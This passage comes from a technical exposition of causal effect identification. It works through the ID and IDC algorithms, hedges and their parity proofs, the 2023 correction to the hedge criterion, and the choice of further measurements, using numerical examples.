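P(v) = P(s₁ | do(v∖s₁)) × … × P(s_k | do(v∖s_k))

where v∖s stands for the values of all recorded variables outside s. Each factor is the distribution of one c-component when somebody sets all the other recorded variables. In the smoking example the c-components are {X, Y} and {M}, so

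P(x, m, y) = P(x, y | do(m)) × P(m | do(x, y))

Writing the joint distribution as a sum over the genotype u shows why. The sum is Σ_u P(u) P(x | u) P(m | x) P(y | m, u). P(m | x) does not contain u, so it can move in front of the sum. The remaining sum, Σ_u P(u) P(x | u) P(y | m, u), is the truncated factorisation for an intervention on tar. The same separation works in every graph, because a hidden variable that directly affected variables in two c-components would connect them by a bidirected edge, making them a single c-component.

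Calculating the factors does not require the hidden variables. Each factor is a product of the kind the previous section called Q, with causes ordered before effects. For {X, Y} it is P(x) P(y | x, m), which for a smoker with tar and cancer is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Summing over the genotype gives the same value, 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.4.

Difficulties start when an intervention removes part of a c-component. Removing X shrinks the set {X, Y} to {Y}, and P(y | do(x, m)) is not one of the factors of P(v). The algorithm has to extract it from the factor for {X, Y}. In the smoking example, summing that factor over x is enough. Other graphs need several rounds of extraction, and in some graphs extraction is impossible.

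### The seven lines

Shpitser and Pearl describe ID as a simplified version of an algorithm from Jin Tian's 2002 doctoral thesis. ID takes four inputs: the outcomes Y, the variables X that the analyst acts on, a distribution P and a graph G. Each call checks the algorithm's numbered lines in order and carries out the first one whose condition holds. Lines 2, 3, 4 and 7 call the algorithm again on a changed problem.

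1. If X is empty, sum P over everything except Y and return the result. Without an action, the effect is an ordinary distribution.
2. If some variables are neither in Y nor ancestors of Y, sum them out of P, delete them from the graph and start again. They enter no function that helps to determine Y.
3. If some variables outside X can reach Y only through X, or not at all, add them to the variables acted on and start again. By rule 3, setting them makes no difference to Y once X is set. The benefit is a simpler graph, because an action removes incoming edges.
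4. Take X out of the graph. If the rest falls into several c-components, find the distribution of each one when somebody sets all the other variables, multiply the answers, and sum over everything except X and Y. This is the c-component factorisation, applied to the distribution after the intervention.
5. Otherwise a single c-component S remains. If the whole graph, including X, is also one c-component, stop and report failure, because the two together form a hedge, which proves that no formula exists.
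6. If S is a complete c-component of the whole graph, no bidirected edge joins it to X. Conditioning on X then gives the same result as acting on it. Return the product of P(vᵢ | all earlier variables) over the members of S, summed over those members that are not in Y.
7. If S is only part of a larger c-component S′, act on everything outside S′ first. The result is the factor of S′, which is computable. Start again with this factor as the new distribution, the variables in S′ and the edges among them as the new graph, and only those members of X that belong to S′ as the variables acted on.

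In the smoking example, line 4 applies first because M and Y share no bidirected edge. It splits the problem into P(m | do(x, y)) and P(y | do(x, m)). Lines 2 and 6 reduce the first to P(m | x), and lines 7, 2 and 1 reduce the second to Σ_x′ P(y | x′, m) P(x′). Their product, summed over m, is again the front-door formula.

### A full run on the Napkin graph

The previous section ended with the graph R → T → X → Y with R ↔ X and R ↔ Y, in which every simple check fails although the effect is identifiable. The literature usually calls the first two variables W and Z, and it calls the graph the "Napkin" because Pearl reportedly sketched it on one.

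Suppose a city runs a training course for people who are looking for work. Applicants sit an aptitude test (W), and the city offers free places (Z) on the basis of the result alone. Some applicants take the course (X), with or without a free place, and some find a job (Y). Applicants who live near the training centre arrive rested for the test and are also more likely to take the course, which gives W ↔ X. Skill with numbers improves both the test result and the chance of a job, which gives W ↔ Y. Nobody has recorded where applicants live (N) or how skilled they are (K). In this invented model N and K are independent fair coins, and

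- P(W=1 | N, K) = 0.1 + 0.4N + 0.4K
- P(Z=1 | W) = 0.1 + 0.8W
- P(X=1 | Z, N) = 0.1 + 0.4Z + 0.4N
- P(Y=1 | X, K) = 0.2 + 0.2X + 0.4K

The course raises the chance of a job from 0.40 to 0.60, so its true effect is 0.20. No choice of adjustment variables recovers it:

| Adjusting for | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.25 |
| W | 0.17 |
| Z | 0.18 |
| W and Z | 0.16 |

In *Causal Inference with the Napkin Graph*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trace the failure to the collider W, the same structure that causes bias in the M-shaped graph. The front-door criterion does not apply either, because no recorded variable lies between X and Y.

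The ID algorithm needs four calls.

| Call | Variables in the graph | Acting on | Line | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W, Z, X, Y | X | 3 | W and Z reach Y only through X, so they join the variables acted on |
| 2 | W, Z, X, Y | W, Z, X | 7 | {Y} is part of the c-component {W, X, Y}, so Z leaves the graph |
| 3 | W, X, Y | W, X | 2 | W is no longer an ancestor of Y, so W is summed out |
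| 4 | X, Y | X | 6 | No bidirected edge is left, so the algorithm conditions on X |

Call 1 changes the query from P(y | do(x)) to P(y | do(w, z, x)), which has the same value. Call 2 replaces P(v) with the factor of {W, X, Y}:

P(w) P(x | z, w) P(y | x, z, w)

In this expression z is no longer random. It is a value that the analyst chooses. The loss of Z also removes the arrows W → Z and Z → X, so W now has no outgoing arrows and only its two bidirected edges. Call 3 can therefore sum it out, which leaves

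Σ_w P(x, y | z, w) P(w)

Removing W does not create a bidirected edge between X and Y, because W was a collider between them and its two hidden causes are independent. Call 4 faces the graph X → Y with no confounding, and returns the probability of y given x in the distribution that call 3 produced:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(x, y | z, w) P(w) / Σ_w P(x | z, w) P(w)

Guo and colleagues read this as a ratio of two effects of Z. The numerator is the effect of a free place on taking the course and finding a job together, and the denominator is its effect on taking the course. With Z = 1, the recorded data supply these numbers:

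| | W=1 | W=0 | Average, weighted by P(w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(X=1, Y=1 \| Z=1, W) | 0.524 | 0.316 | 0.42 |
| P(X=1 \| Z=1, W) | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The ratio is 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60. The same calculation for people who do not take the course gives 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.40. The difference, 0.20, is the true effect.

The analyst may choose any z that occurs at every test result. With Z = 0 the first ratio becomes 0.18 / 0.30, which is again 0.60. This agreement is a Verma constraint, and Guo and colleagues connect it to the assumption that Z affects Y only through X. The analyst can use it to test the graph. If a free place raised the chance of a job by 0.1 other than through X, for instance by looking good on an application, the formula would return 0.70 with Z = 1 and 0.60 with Z = 0.

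If something unrecorded influenced both taking the course and finding a job, the graph would also contain the edge X ↔ Y. The first three calls would be the same, but the fourth would receive the bow arc graph, and the algorithm would fail at line 5.

### Fixing one variable at a time

Richardson and colleagues restated the algorithm using a single operation called fixing, which cut its description from two pages to one line. In Shpitser's version, a variable is fixable if no chain of bidirected edges connects it to any of its descendants. The directed path to a descendant and the bidirected chain may pass through different variables.

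Fixing a variable deletes all edges into it from the graph and divides the distribution by the probability of that variable given its non-descendants. The resulting graph and distribution describe what happens when somebody sets the variable from outside.

To find P(y | do(x)), the analyst then proceeds as follows:

1. Collect Y and every variable with a directed path to Y that avoids X.
2. Divide this collection into c-components, using only the edges among its members.
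3. For each of these c-components, go back to the full graph and try to fix every variable outside it, one after another.

The effect is identifiable exactly when step 3 succeeds for every c-component. Its formula is then the product of the resulting distributions, summed over the collected variables other than Y.

In the Napkin graph the collection is {Y}, so the analyst has to fix W, Z and X. At first, W is not fixable because it shares a bidirected edge with its descendant X, and X is not fixable because the chain X ↔ W ↔ Y joins it to its descendant Y. Z has no bidirected edges, so it can be fixed first. *Toward a Semiparametric Efficiency Theory under Equality Constraints in Nested Markov Models* (2026) carries out this step by dividing P(v) by P(z | w), which leaves P(w) P(x | z, w) P(y | x, z, w), the same expression as in call 2. W now has no descendants and becomes fixable. Fixing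 a variable without descendants amounts to summing it out, which also removes its bidirected edges. X then becomes fixable, and dividing by its probability in the current distribution produces the ratio.

Z, W, X was the only possible order here, but the analyst does not have to find it by trial and error. Shpitser explains that fixing only removes edges, and that removing an edge cannot make a fixable variable unfixable. The analyst can therefore fix any fixable variable next and never has to undo a step. If at some point none of the remaining variables is fixable, no other order would have worked either.

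This greatly shortens the running time. Nineteen variables have about 10¹⁷ possible orders, but fixing them takes at most 19 + 18 + … + 1 = 190 checks, each a simple search of the graph. There are never more c-components than variables, so the total work grows polynomially.

Lodato and colleagues bound the number of calls in the seven-line version by studying the order in which the lines can fire. When the effect is identifiable, line 4 fires at most once, and line 2 always follows line 7. With n variables, and k parts after line 4 (or k = 1 if it does not fire), the run takes at most 3 + k(n + 1) calls. For the Napkin graph the limit is 8 calls, and the run took 4. These limits apply only to finding the formula. Evaluating it can still take a lot of computation, since a sum over 30 binary variables has about a billion terms.

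### Effects among people with a known characteristic

Analysts often want an effect for a particular group, such as the effect of smoking on cancer at a certain age. The quantity is then a conditional effect,

P(y | do(x), z) = P(y, z | do(x)) / P(z | do(x))

We also need conditional effects to evaluate treatment plans in which a doctor chooses a second drug after seeing how a patient responds to the first. In *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, first presented in 2006, Shpitser and Pearl (2012) show that the outcome of such a policy is a weighted average of conditional effects. The condition z must be compatible with the action, so the effect of smoking among people who do not smoke is a counterfactual query, which requires other algorithms.

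The obvious approach is to run ID on P(y, z | do(x)) and divide. But this can fail even though the conditional effect is identifiable. The IDC algorithm therefore has a preparatory step:

1. If rule 2 allows some member of Z to change from an observation into an action, make the change and start again.
2. When no such member is left, run ID for the joint effect on Y and the rest of Z, and divide the answer by its sum over y.

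Shpitser and Pearl prove that rule 2 can convert a single largest set of observations, so the order of the changes in the first step does not matter. They also prove that, after the conversion, the conditional effect is identifiable if and only if the joint effect is. So if ID fails in the second step, no other method can identify the conditional effect.

Conditioning can make an effect identifiable. For example, in the graph X → Z → Y with X ↔ Z, let X be exercise, Z body weight and Y knee pain. The bidirected edge represents an unrecorded interest in healthy eating that influences both exercise and weight. The effect of exercise on knee pain is not identifiable, because its effect on weight is not. Among people of a given weight, however, exercise has no further effect on knee pain, so P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | z). IDC derives this by replacing the observation of weight with an intervention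 on it, after which ID succeeds at line 6.

Conditioning can also make an identifiable effect unidentifiable. In the graph X → Z ← Y with X ↔ Z, let X be private tutoring, Y family wealth and Z admission to a university, with unrecorded ambition affecting both tutoring and admission. Tutoring does not affect wealth, so P(y | do(x)) = P(y). But if every applicant received tutoring, the share of admitted students who are wealthy, P(y | do(x), z), would depend on how much tutoring helps poor and rich applicants get in, and ambition confounds that effect. Rule 2 does not apply to Z because of the arrow from Y, and ID fails on the joint effect P(y, z | do(x)).

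Tian's 2004 algorithm for conditional effects is unsound. Shpitser and Pearl give a graph on which it reports success for an effect that is not identifiable.

### What completeness covers

The do-calculus is complete for both kinds of query, P(y | do(x)) and P(y | do(x), z). To prove this, Shpitser and Pearl show that every line of ID and IDC can be rewritten as a series of do-calculus and probability steps. In the Napkin run, for example, line 3 is an application of rule 3. Since the two algorithms find every identifiable effect, these steps are enough to do the same.

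This result assumes that the analyst has the joint distribution of all the recorded variables. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026) note in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* that earlier work had never formally defined completeness of the do-calculus for identification problems in general. They define it to mean that every identifiable effect can be derived through a sequence of the three rules and standard probability manipulations. The older results hold under this definition, but completeness fails when the input may be any collection of distributions. Their counterexample, which involves no intervention, has four recorded variables (X, Z, W and T) and one hidden variable. The analyst knows only the joint distributions of three pairs, (X, Z), (X, T) and (Z, W). The graph and these three distributions determine the joint distribution of W and T, but no sequence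 of rules leads to it.

### Software and its output

Tikka and Karvanen's R package causaleffect implements both ID and IDC. The user enters a graph, writing each bidirected edge as a pair of opposite arrows marked as unobserved, and names the treatment, the outcome and any conditioning variables. If the effect is identifiable, the package returns its formula as text. In November 2026, Lodato and colleagues mentioned both this package and a Python library by Pedemonte and colleagues, also called causaleffect.

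Some causal inference programs give more conclusive answers than others. When Tikka and Karvanen surveyed the R packages in 2017, they found no other with a complete identification algorithm. The package pcalg covered the generalised back-door criterion but not the front-door criterion. The free tool DAGitty searched for sufficient adjustment sets and also had no complete test.

The formulas are correct but often longer than they need to be. For a conditional effect in one of Tikka and Karvanen's examples, the package returns P(z | w, x) divided by its sum over z, even though that sum is always 1. In a more serious case from *Enhancing Identification of Causal Effects by Pruning* (Tikka and Karvanen, 2018), ID's answer for a graph with eight recorded variables runs over several lines and contains a ratio of large sums. An equivalent formula uses only four of the variables and has no ratio.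 An analyst who used the longer version would have to measure four unnecessary variables, any of which might have missing or inaccurate values. The paper's improved algorithm removes such variables from the graph before and during the run.

*A fast and sound algorithm to simplify summations in interventional queries expressions* (Lodato, Hiranandani and Iyer, 2026) instead gives a procedure that automatically simplifies the finished formula. In the graph A → C ← B, ID gives the effect of B on C as Σ_a P(a) P(c | a, b), which the procedure reduces to P(c | b) because A and B are independent.

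The formula the algorithm returns can also depend on the order in which it lists the variables. In *On the trajectories of the ID algorithm*, Lodato and colleagues give a graph for which one valid order produces a ratio of sums and another produces an equivalent formula without a ratio. They also provide a way to test, before running the algorithm, whether an order that avoids the ratio exists. No such order exists for the Napkin graph, because the algorithm sums out W, which is an ancestor of X.

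When an effect is not identifiable, the R package stops with an error message that lists the two sets of variables forming the hedge. In one of Tikka and Karvanen's examples, the query is the effect of X on Y, and the sets are {Z₁, X, Z₂} and {Z₂}. Neither set contains Y because the message describes the subproblem on which the algorithm failed, here the effect of Z₁ and X on Z₂.

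## Reading a failure: hedges, and why no method can do better

*Complete Identification Methods for Causal Inference* (Shpitser, 2008) proves that no other method can succeed where the ID algorithm fails. For each failure, the proof constructs two models that produce the same data but give different values for the effect.

### The two-variable graph

The smallest graph in which the effect of X on Y cannot be identified is the bow arc graph, X → Y with X ↔ Y. The smoking example reduces to this graph when nobody records tar. Models A, B and C from the introduction to identifiability all fit the same data in this graph but give different effects of smoking.

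It helps to divide people by what they do when nobody intervenes. If everyone had to smoke, the half who smoke anyway would still have a cancer rate of 0.77. The other half would have some unknown rate q, so that

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.77 + 0.5 × q

No record contains any information about q, because the people it describes do not smoke.

| Model | q | P(Y=1 \| do(X=1)) | Effect of smoking |
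|---|---|---|---|
| A: smoking and genotype both matter | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| B: smoking is harmless | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C: no confounding | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The graph allows any q between 0 and 1, since a hidden variable that influences whether people smoke may also influence how their bodies would respond to smoke. The same reasoning applies to any other figures, as long as some people smoke and some do not. So in this graph, no positive distribution of X and Y determines the effect, although each one limits it to a range, as *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) notes, citing Charles Manski's bounds.

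A larger sample cannot separate the three models. As Pearl (2018) notes in *Can DAGs Do the Un-doable?*, if we cannot answer a question with an infinite sample, we cannot answer it with a finite one either.

Pearl was responding to Igor Mandel, who had asked about a researcher studying the calories in food. She measures water, fibre and carbohydrates but does not know about fat and protein, and her regression gives water a non-zero coefficient. Mandel wanted a way to tell from the data that water's true effect is zero. He reported criteria that had separated real from spurious coefficients in many but not all simulated datasets. Pearl answered that for any criterion based only on the joint distribution, he could construct a model with hidden variables that fits the data perfectly but makes the criterion's answer wrong. A criterion that does well in simulations must therefore depend on some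 property of the simulated mechanisms, and assuming that real mechanisms share this property is a causal assumption.

### The parity proof

For the bow arc graph, Shpitser and Pearl use a different pair of models, which has the advantage of extending to larger graphs. The models rely on the parity of several bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise.

Some staircase lamps have two switches and are lit exactly when the switches' positions differ. Suppose that one switch, X, is visible and the other is hidden, and that every evening a hidden timer sets both to the same position, chosen by a coin toss U. The positions never differ, so the lamp Y stays dark. Someone who only watches would conclude that the visible switch has no effect on the lamp. But if that person sets the visible switch by hand, the positions will differ and the lamp will light half the time.

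A lamp that never lights violates positivity, because lit evenings have probability zero. We fix this by adding a noise bit N, which is 1 with probability 0.1. In the first model, a loose contact reverses the state of the lamp when N is 1. In the second, the switches have no effect on the lamp, which lights only when N is 1.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | U | U |
| Y | parity of X, U and N | N |
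| P(Y=1 \| X=0), observed | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| P(Y=1 \| X=1), observed | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| P(Y=1 \| do(X=1)) | **0.5** | **0.1** |

In model 1, X equals U when nobody intervenes, so the two cancel and only N is left. Setting X by intervention removes the cancellation, and Y becomes as random as U.

Setting X to 0 in model 1 also lights the lamp half the time, so the difference between the two settings is zero in both models. But the models give different values for P(y | do(x)), the quantity the theorem concerns. Models B and C show that the difference between settings is not identifiable in this graph either.

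### C-forests and hedges

A hedge is the general form of this obstacle. Väänänen, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What Should We Measure Next?*, build up the definition in steps, which apply to any selection of the graph's variables and edges:

- A forest is a graph in which every variable has at most one child. The variables without children are its roots, so the arrows run towards the roots.
- A C-forest is a forest in which chains of bidirected edges connect all the variables.
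- A hedge for P(y | do(x)) is a pair of C-forests, F and F′, with the same roots. F′ is part of F. F contains at least one of the variables in X, and F′ contains none. Every root is an outcome or has a directed path to an outcome that avoids X.

In the bow arc graph, F consists of X and Y with both edges, F′ is Y alone, and Y is the root. The name "hedge" comes from a picture in Shpitser and Pearl's paper, in which F′ grows into F by adding branches but keeps the same roots, and the intervention then trims the hedge by cutting the edges into X.

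A hedge can be harder to see when the treatment shares no hidden confounder with its child. Let X be gym membership, A exercise, B diet and Y blood pressure. Membership affects blood pressure only through exercise, and diet affects it directly. Two other causes are hidden. Concern about health influences both membership and diet, and free time influences both exercise and diet. The graph is X → A → Y and B → Y, with X ↔ B and A ↔ B.

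Here F consists of X, A and B with the arrow X → A and the two bidirected edges. F′ consists of A and B with the edge A ↔ B. Both have the roots A and B, which lead to Y without passing through X. Adjusting for diet does not solve the problem, because it blocks the path X ↔ B → Y but opens X ↔ B ↔ A → Y, where B is a collider.

Shpitser and Pearl arrived at this definition by generalising the bow arc graph in two stages. They first considered C-forests with a single root and proved that in such a graph the effect of any other variables on the root is never identifiable. It follows that the direct effect on Y, where an intervention sets all the parents of Y, is non-identifiable exactly when the graph contains a C-forest with Y as its only root. A C-forest with several roots does not by itself prevent identification, and they give a five-variable example with two roots in which the effect of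 X on both roots is identifiable. The definition excludes such cases by requiring a second, smaller forest.

### Why a hedge rules out every formula

The parity construction also works for the gym example. Let C (concern about health) and T (free time) be fair coins, and let N₁ and N₂ be noise bits, each equal to 1 with probability 0.1.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X, membership | C | C |
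| A, exercise | parity of X and T | T |
| B, diet | parity of C, T and N₁ | parity of T and N₁ |
| Y, blood pressure | parity of A, B and N₂ | parity of A, B and N₂ |
| P(Y=1), observed | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| P(Y=1 \| do(X=1)) | **0.50** | **0.18** |

In both models, X and A are distributed as independent fair coins, B differs from A in 10 per cent of cases, and Y depends on A and B in the same way. The joint distribution of all four variables is therefore identical. In model 1, concern about health affects exercise through membership and diet directly, and these effects cancel when Y combines exercise and diet. Intervening on membership removes the influence on exercise but not the influence on diet, so Y becomes a fair coin. In model 2, neither exercise nor diet responds to membership or to concern about health, so the intervention does not change the distribution of Y.

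For an arbitrary hedge, the proof keeps just enough bidirected edges to connect the variables in F and makes the hidden variable behind each edge a fair coin. In the first model, every variable in F is the parity of its inputs. Each coin is an input to two variables, and each of those variables has exactly one directed path to a root because no variable in a forest has more than one child. Every coin therefore reaches the roots twice and cancels, so the number of roots equal to 1 is always even.

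Counting shows that the data have no other pattern. If F has n variables, it has n − 1 coins, which have 2ⁿ⁻¹ equally likely outcomes. Shpitser and Pearl show that different outcomes produce different values of the recorded variables. Exactly 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations of values have an even number of roots equal to 1, so these combinations are equally likely and no others occur.

In the second model, the variables in F′ depend only on one another and on the coins they share. These coins also cancel at the roots, so the resulting distribution is the same as in the first model. Adding identical noise bits at the roots of both models gives every combination of values a positive probability.

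Suppose we set a treatment in F. Bidirected edges connect everything in F, so one of them must join a variable that is the treatment or lies upstream of it to a variable that is neither. The coin behind this edge has one route to the roots through the treatment and another that avoids it. The intervention blocks only the route through the treatment, so the coin no longer cancels. In the first model, the parity of the roots becomes even or odd with equal probability, while in the second it does not change.

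To carry the disagreement to the outcome Y, the construction sets each variable between the roots and Y to the parity of its parents, apart from a little noise. All other variables in the graph can be independent coin flips, because an arrow allows an influence without requiring one.

This last stage shows that when the algorithm fails on an intermediate quantity, summing over the intermediate variables never removes the ambiguity. For example, if it fails on the joint effect of gym membership on exercise and diet, the effect on blood pressure is not identifiable either. P(y | do(x)) is identifiable if and only if the joint distribution of Y and all its ancestors in the graph without X is identifiable under an intervention that sets all the other variables. Akbari, Etesami and Kiyavash (2022) state this equivalence in *Experimental Design for Causal Effect Identification* and credit it to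 several earlier papers.

### Why every failure contains a hedge

Completeness also requires the converse, that the algorithm never fails without a hedge. This is easiest to see in the version that fixes one variable at a time. It collects Y and the variables that can reach Y without passing through X. For each c-component of this set, it then tries to fix every variable outside that c-component. The algorithm can fix a variable unless that variable shares a c-component with one of its descendants.

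Suppose the procedure gets stuck for some c-component D, leaving a set L of variables outside D, none of which is fixable. Three facts follow.

- Every variable in L has a directed path to D. Otherwise, following the arrows from it would lead to a leftover variable with no remaining descendants, and such a variable is always fixable.
- Chains of bidirected edges connect every variable in L to D. Otherwise some leftover variables would form a c-component of their own. The last of them in causal order would have no descendant in that c-component, and would be fixable.
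- L contains at least one treatment. Otherwise all of L could reach Y without passing through X and would belong to the collection. Since bidirected chains connect L to D, its variables would then be members of D, not leftovers.

After surplus arrows are removed, D and L together form the larger C-forest and D forms the smaller one, so a failure implies a hedge. A hedge implies that there are two models that no data can distinguish, and no formula can give the effect in both. Because the algorithm is also sound, it is correct both when it returns a formula and when it fails.

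In the seven-line version, line 5 returns two sets of variables with the edges among them. Väänänen and colleagues point out that this pair is not yet a hedge, but that one is easy to extract from it. To do so, we delete all arrows that leave variables in the smaller set, which makes each of these variables a root, and keep only one outgoing arrow for every other variable, on a path towards the roots.

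The hedge shows which additional assumptions could make the effect identifiable. In the gym example, an analyst who could argue that free time does not influence both exercise and diet would delete A ↔ B. The only child of X would then be in a different c-component from X, so the effect would pass Tian and Pearl's test. Deleting X ↔ B would also work. But a graph may contain several hedges, and the effect remains non-identifiable until none is left. If the analyst cannot justify deleting any edge, they need new information or a less ambitious question.

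### The 2023 correction

The "hedge criterion" in Shpitser and Pearl's original paper differs slightly from the result above, and Shpitser showed in 2023 that it is false, using a counterexample he credits to Ema Perkovic. According to the criterion, P(y | do(x)) is non-identifiable if and only if the graph contains a hedge for some P(y′ | do(x′)), where y′ is part of y and x′ is part of x.

The criterion mistakenly assumes that if the effect of setting one variable is not identifiable, then neither is the effect of setting that variable together with another. Intervening on the second variable also removes edges from the graph, and those edges may be what made the first effect unidentifiable. Shpitser's counterexample has treatments A₁ and A₂, another variable W and the outcome Y. The effect of setting A₂ alone is not identifiable, because {W, Y} and {W, Y, A₂} form a hedge, but the effect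 of setting both treatments is.

The same is true of the job-training example if a free place also helps people find a job other than through the course, which the earlier test of the graph would detect. If W is the aptitude test, Z a free place, X the course and Y a job, the graph is then W → Z → X → Y and Z → Y, with W ↔ X and W ↔ Y.

If the city sets only X, the test result still influences who gets a free place, and through that, who finds a job. W therefore has a path to Y that avoids X, so the algorithm must find the joint distribution of W and Y when X and Z are both set. It can fix Z but then cannot fix X, because the chain X ↔ W ↔ Y connects X to its child Y. The hedge is {W, Y} inside {W, X, Y}.

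If the city decides both who gets a free place and who takes the course, the test result W no longer influences anything and drops out. No confounding between X and Y remains, and P(y | do(z, x)) equals the ratio derived earlier for the effect of the course alone, evaluated at the chosen z. That ratio is 0.70 with a free place and 0.60 without one. The difference was evidence against the original graph, but with the arrow Z → Y added, each value is correct for its own z. An analyst who relied on the published criterion would have found the hedge for X alone and wrongly given up on P(y | do(z, x)).

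Shpitser gives three corrected conditions. Each holds exactly when the algorithm fails:

1. The graph contains a hedge for P(y | do(x)) itself, with the full set of treatments.
2. For some c-component D of the collected variables, the procedure cannot fix everything outside D.
3. For some such D, the smallest set containing D that the procedure can isolate is larger than D.

The part of the old criterion about subsets of outcomes was harmless. If the joint distribution of two outcomes under an intervention is identifiable, summing over one outcome gives the distribution of the other.

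Shpitser and Pearl's graphical criterion for conditional effects also allows subsets of the treatments, and its proof cites the faulty result. When the conditioning set is empty, the criterion reduces to the old hedge criterion, so the same counterexample refutes it. The ID algorithm is unaffected because it never searches for hedges among subsets of the treatments, and Shpitser confirms that it is sound and complete.

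### What "complete" covers

A complete procedure fails only when no procedure could succeed with the same assumptions and data. Here the only assumptions are those expressed in the causal graph. Shpitser and Pearl say that a hedge is present in every non-identifiable case "if we make no restrictions on the type of function that can appear". Restricting the functions rules out some models, and those that remain may all give the same value for the effect.

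Other knowledge that a graph cannot express may also change whether an effect is identifiable. *On the Granularity of Causal Effect Identifiability* (Chen and Darwiche, 2025) describes a company in which an employee's degree influences both job level and salary. Nobody has recorded the degrees, so the effect of job level on salary is not identifiable. Suppose, however, that the company bases job level only on age for employees with at least ten years of experience. Their degrees then cannot confound the effect, which is identifiable for them as P(salary | level, at least ten years). The arrow from degree to job level has to stay in the graph for everyone else, so the ID algorithm, which receives only the graph, would report failure.

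When the graph and P(v) are the only information, narrowing the question to particular values of x and y does not help. Chen and Darwiche prove that P(y | do(x)) is then identifiable either for all values of x and y or for none. For example, a city may just want to know how many accidents there would be with speed limits on every street, but it can identify that number only if it can also identify the number without any limits.

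The result also depends on the graph the analyst has drawn. A bidirected edge added out of caution can create a hedge even if the confounder it represents does not exist. The algorithm's failure then correctly indicates that the stated assumptions are too weak, but it does not mean that the real mechanisms are confounded.

The theorems also require positivity and the full joint distribution of the recorded variables. *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* (2023) points out that two later works on related problems rely on models that violate positivity. The do-calculus remains complete for certain mixtures of observational and experimental data, but it fails in the earlier counterexample by Kivva and colleagues. Computing the target in that example means solving a system of linear equations. The system may have many solutions, but they all give the target the same value. The do-calculus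 and the usual probability rules can only produce formulas built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and Kivva and colleagues prove that no single formula of this kind works in every model. With such partial data, the lack of a derivation is not evidence that the effect is non-identifiable.

### Whether the counterexamples are contrived

A practical analyst may object that real variables, such as diet or blood pressure, are not parities of hidden coin tosses. The parity models depend on exact cancellation, and a theorem that allows every possible function may seem to have little relevance to the functions found in nature.

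Parity is a convenience of the proof, however, and much more ordinary models disagree too. Models A, B and C contain no cancellation, only risks that add up. Linear models have the same problem. *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) gives two linear models of X, Y and a hidden variable H that have the same distribution of X and Y but different effects, although the analyst knows both the graph and the form of the equations. For a numerical case, let H have variance 1, let X be H plus independent noise of variance 1, and let

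Y = γX + δH + noise

where γ is the effect of X on Y and all the variables are normally distributed with mean zero.

| Effect γ | Confounding δ | Variance of the noise in Y | Variance of X | Variance of Y | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

The variances and the covariance determine the distribution of X and Y, so these three models are indistinguishable. Regressing Y on X gives a slope of 1 in each.

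Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved a general result about how common such disagreement is, now known as the causal hierarchy theorem. In the formal version in *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), the models whose observational distribution determines all their interventional distributions have measure zero among all structural causal models. Roughly, this means that a model picked at random would have no chance of being one of them. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) goes further and finds that the observational distribution never determines all the interventional ones.

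Neither result assumes a graph, so both concern what can be learned from data alone. A graph excludes many of the rival models, which is why the front-door formula can recover the effect of smoking once tar is recorded. When the graph contains a hedge, the parity proof shows only that the effect is ambiguous for at least one distribution. In the bow arc graph, the effect is ambiguous for every positive distribution because q is always unknown. In larger graphs, some datasets may still determine the effect, as in Pearl's trials with imperfect compliance, where the upper and lower bounds sometimes coincide. An analyst whose graph contains a hedge therefore has no formula that works for all data, but the bounds for a particular dataset may be narrow enough to be useful.

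## Gathering further data: new measurements, experiments and proxies

A hedge consists of particular variables and edges, so it narrows down which further data would help. An analyst who cannot justify deleting any edge can measure more of the mechanism behind one of them, experiment on another variable, or look for recorded proxies of the hidden confounder.

### Which mechanism to measure

An arrow in a causal graph usually stands for a chain of intermediate steps, and a bidirected edge stands for common causes that somebody might be able to record. Väänänen and colleagues study what happens when the analyst records one new variable N behind one edge:

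- Expanding an arrow A → B replaces it with A → N → B, where N is a mediator.
- Expanding a bidirected edge A ↔ B replaces it with A ← N → B, where N is a common cause.

Suppose X is smoking, Y is cancer, and the graph is X → Y with X ↔ Y. We can identify the effect of X on Y by recording tar, which expands the arrow and permits front-door adjustment, or by recording the genotype, which expands the bidirected edge and permits back-door adjustment.

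In larger graphs, many expansions do not make the effect identifiable. Väänänen and colleagues prove that expanding an edge makes the effect identifiable if and only if the edge belongs to every hedge. The new variable has no bidirected edges, so it cannot be part of a hedge. The expansion also leaves all other edges in place, so every hedge that did not use the expanded edge remains.

For a single treatment X, three conditions often make it unnecessary to list the hedges. The first two apply to the subgraph containing only Y and its ancestors.

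1. Expanding a bidirected edge works if the edge lies on every bidirected chain between X and any of its children.
2. Expanding the arrow from X to a child works if no other child is connected to X by a bidirected chain.
3. Suppose a bidirected chain joins X to one of its children, and every other variable on the chain is Y or can reach Y without passing through X. Then only the edges of that chain and the arrow from X to that child can work.

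In the gym example, membership X affects blood pressure Y through exercise A, and diet B affects Y directly. The bidirected edges are X ↔ B and A ↔ B. The only chain from X to its child A is X ↔ B ↔ A, so the conditions select three of the five edges.

| Edge | What to record | How to find the effect |
|---|---|---|
| X ↔ B | concern about health | adjust for it |
| A ↔ B | free time | adjust for it and for diet |
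| X → A | visits to the gym | front-door adjustment through visits |

Once free time is recorded, the analyst can adjust for it together with diet, because free time blocks the path that adjusting for diet opens. Recording salt intake as a step between diet and blood pressure would not help, because the arrow B → Y is not in the hedge.

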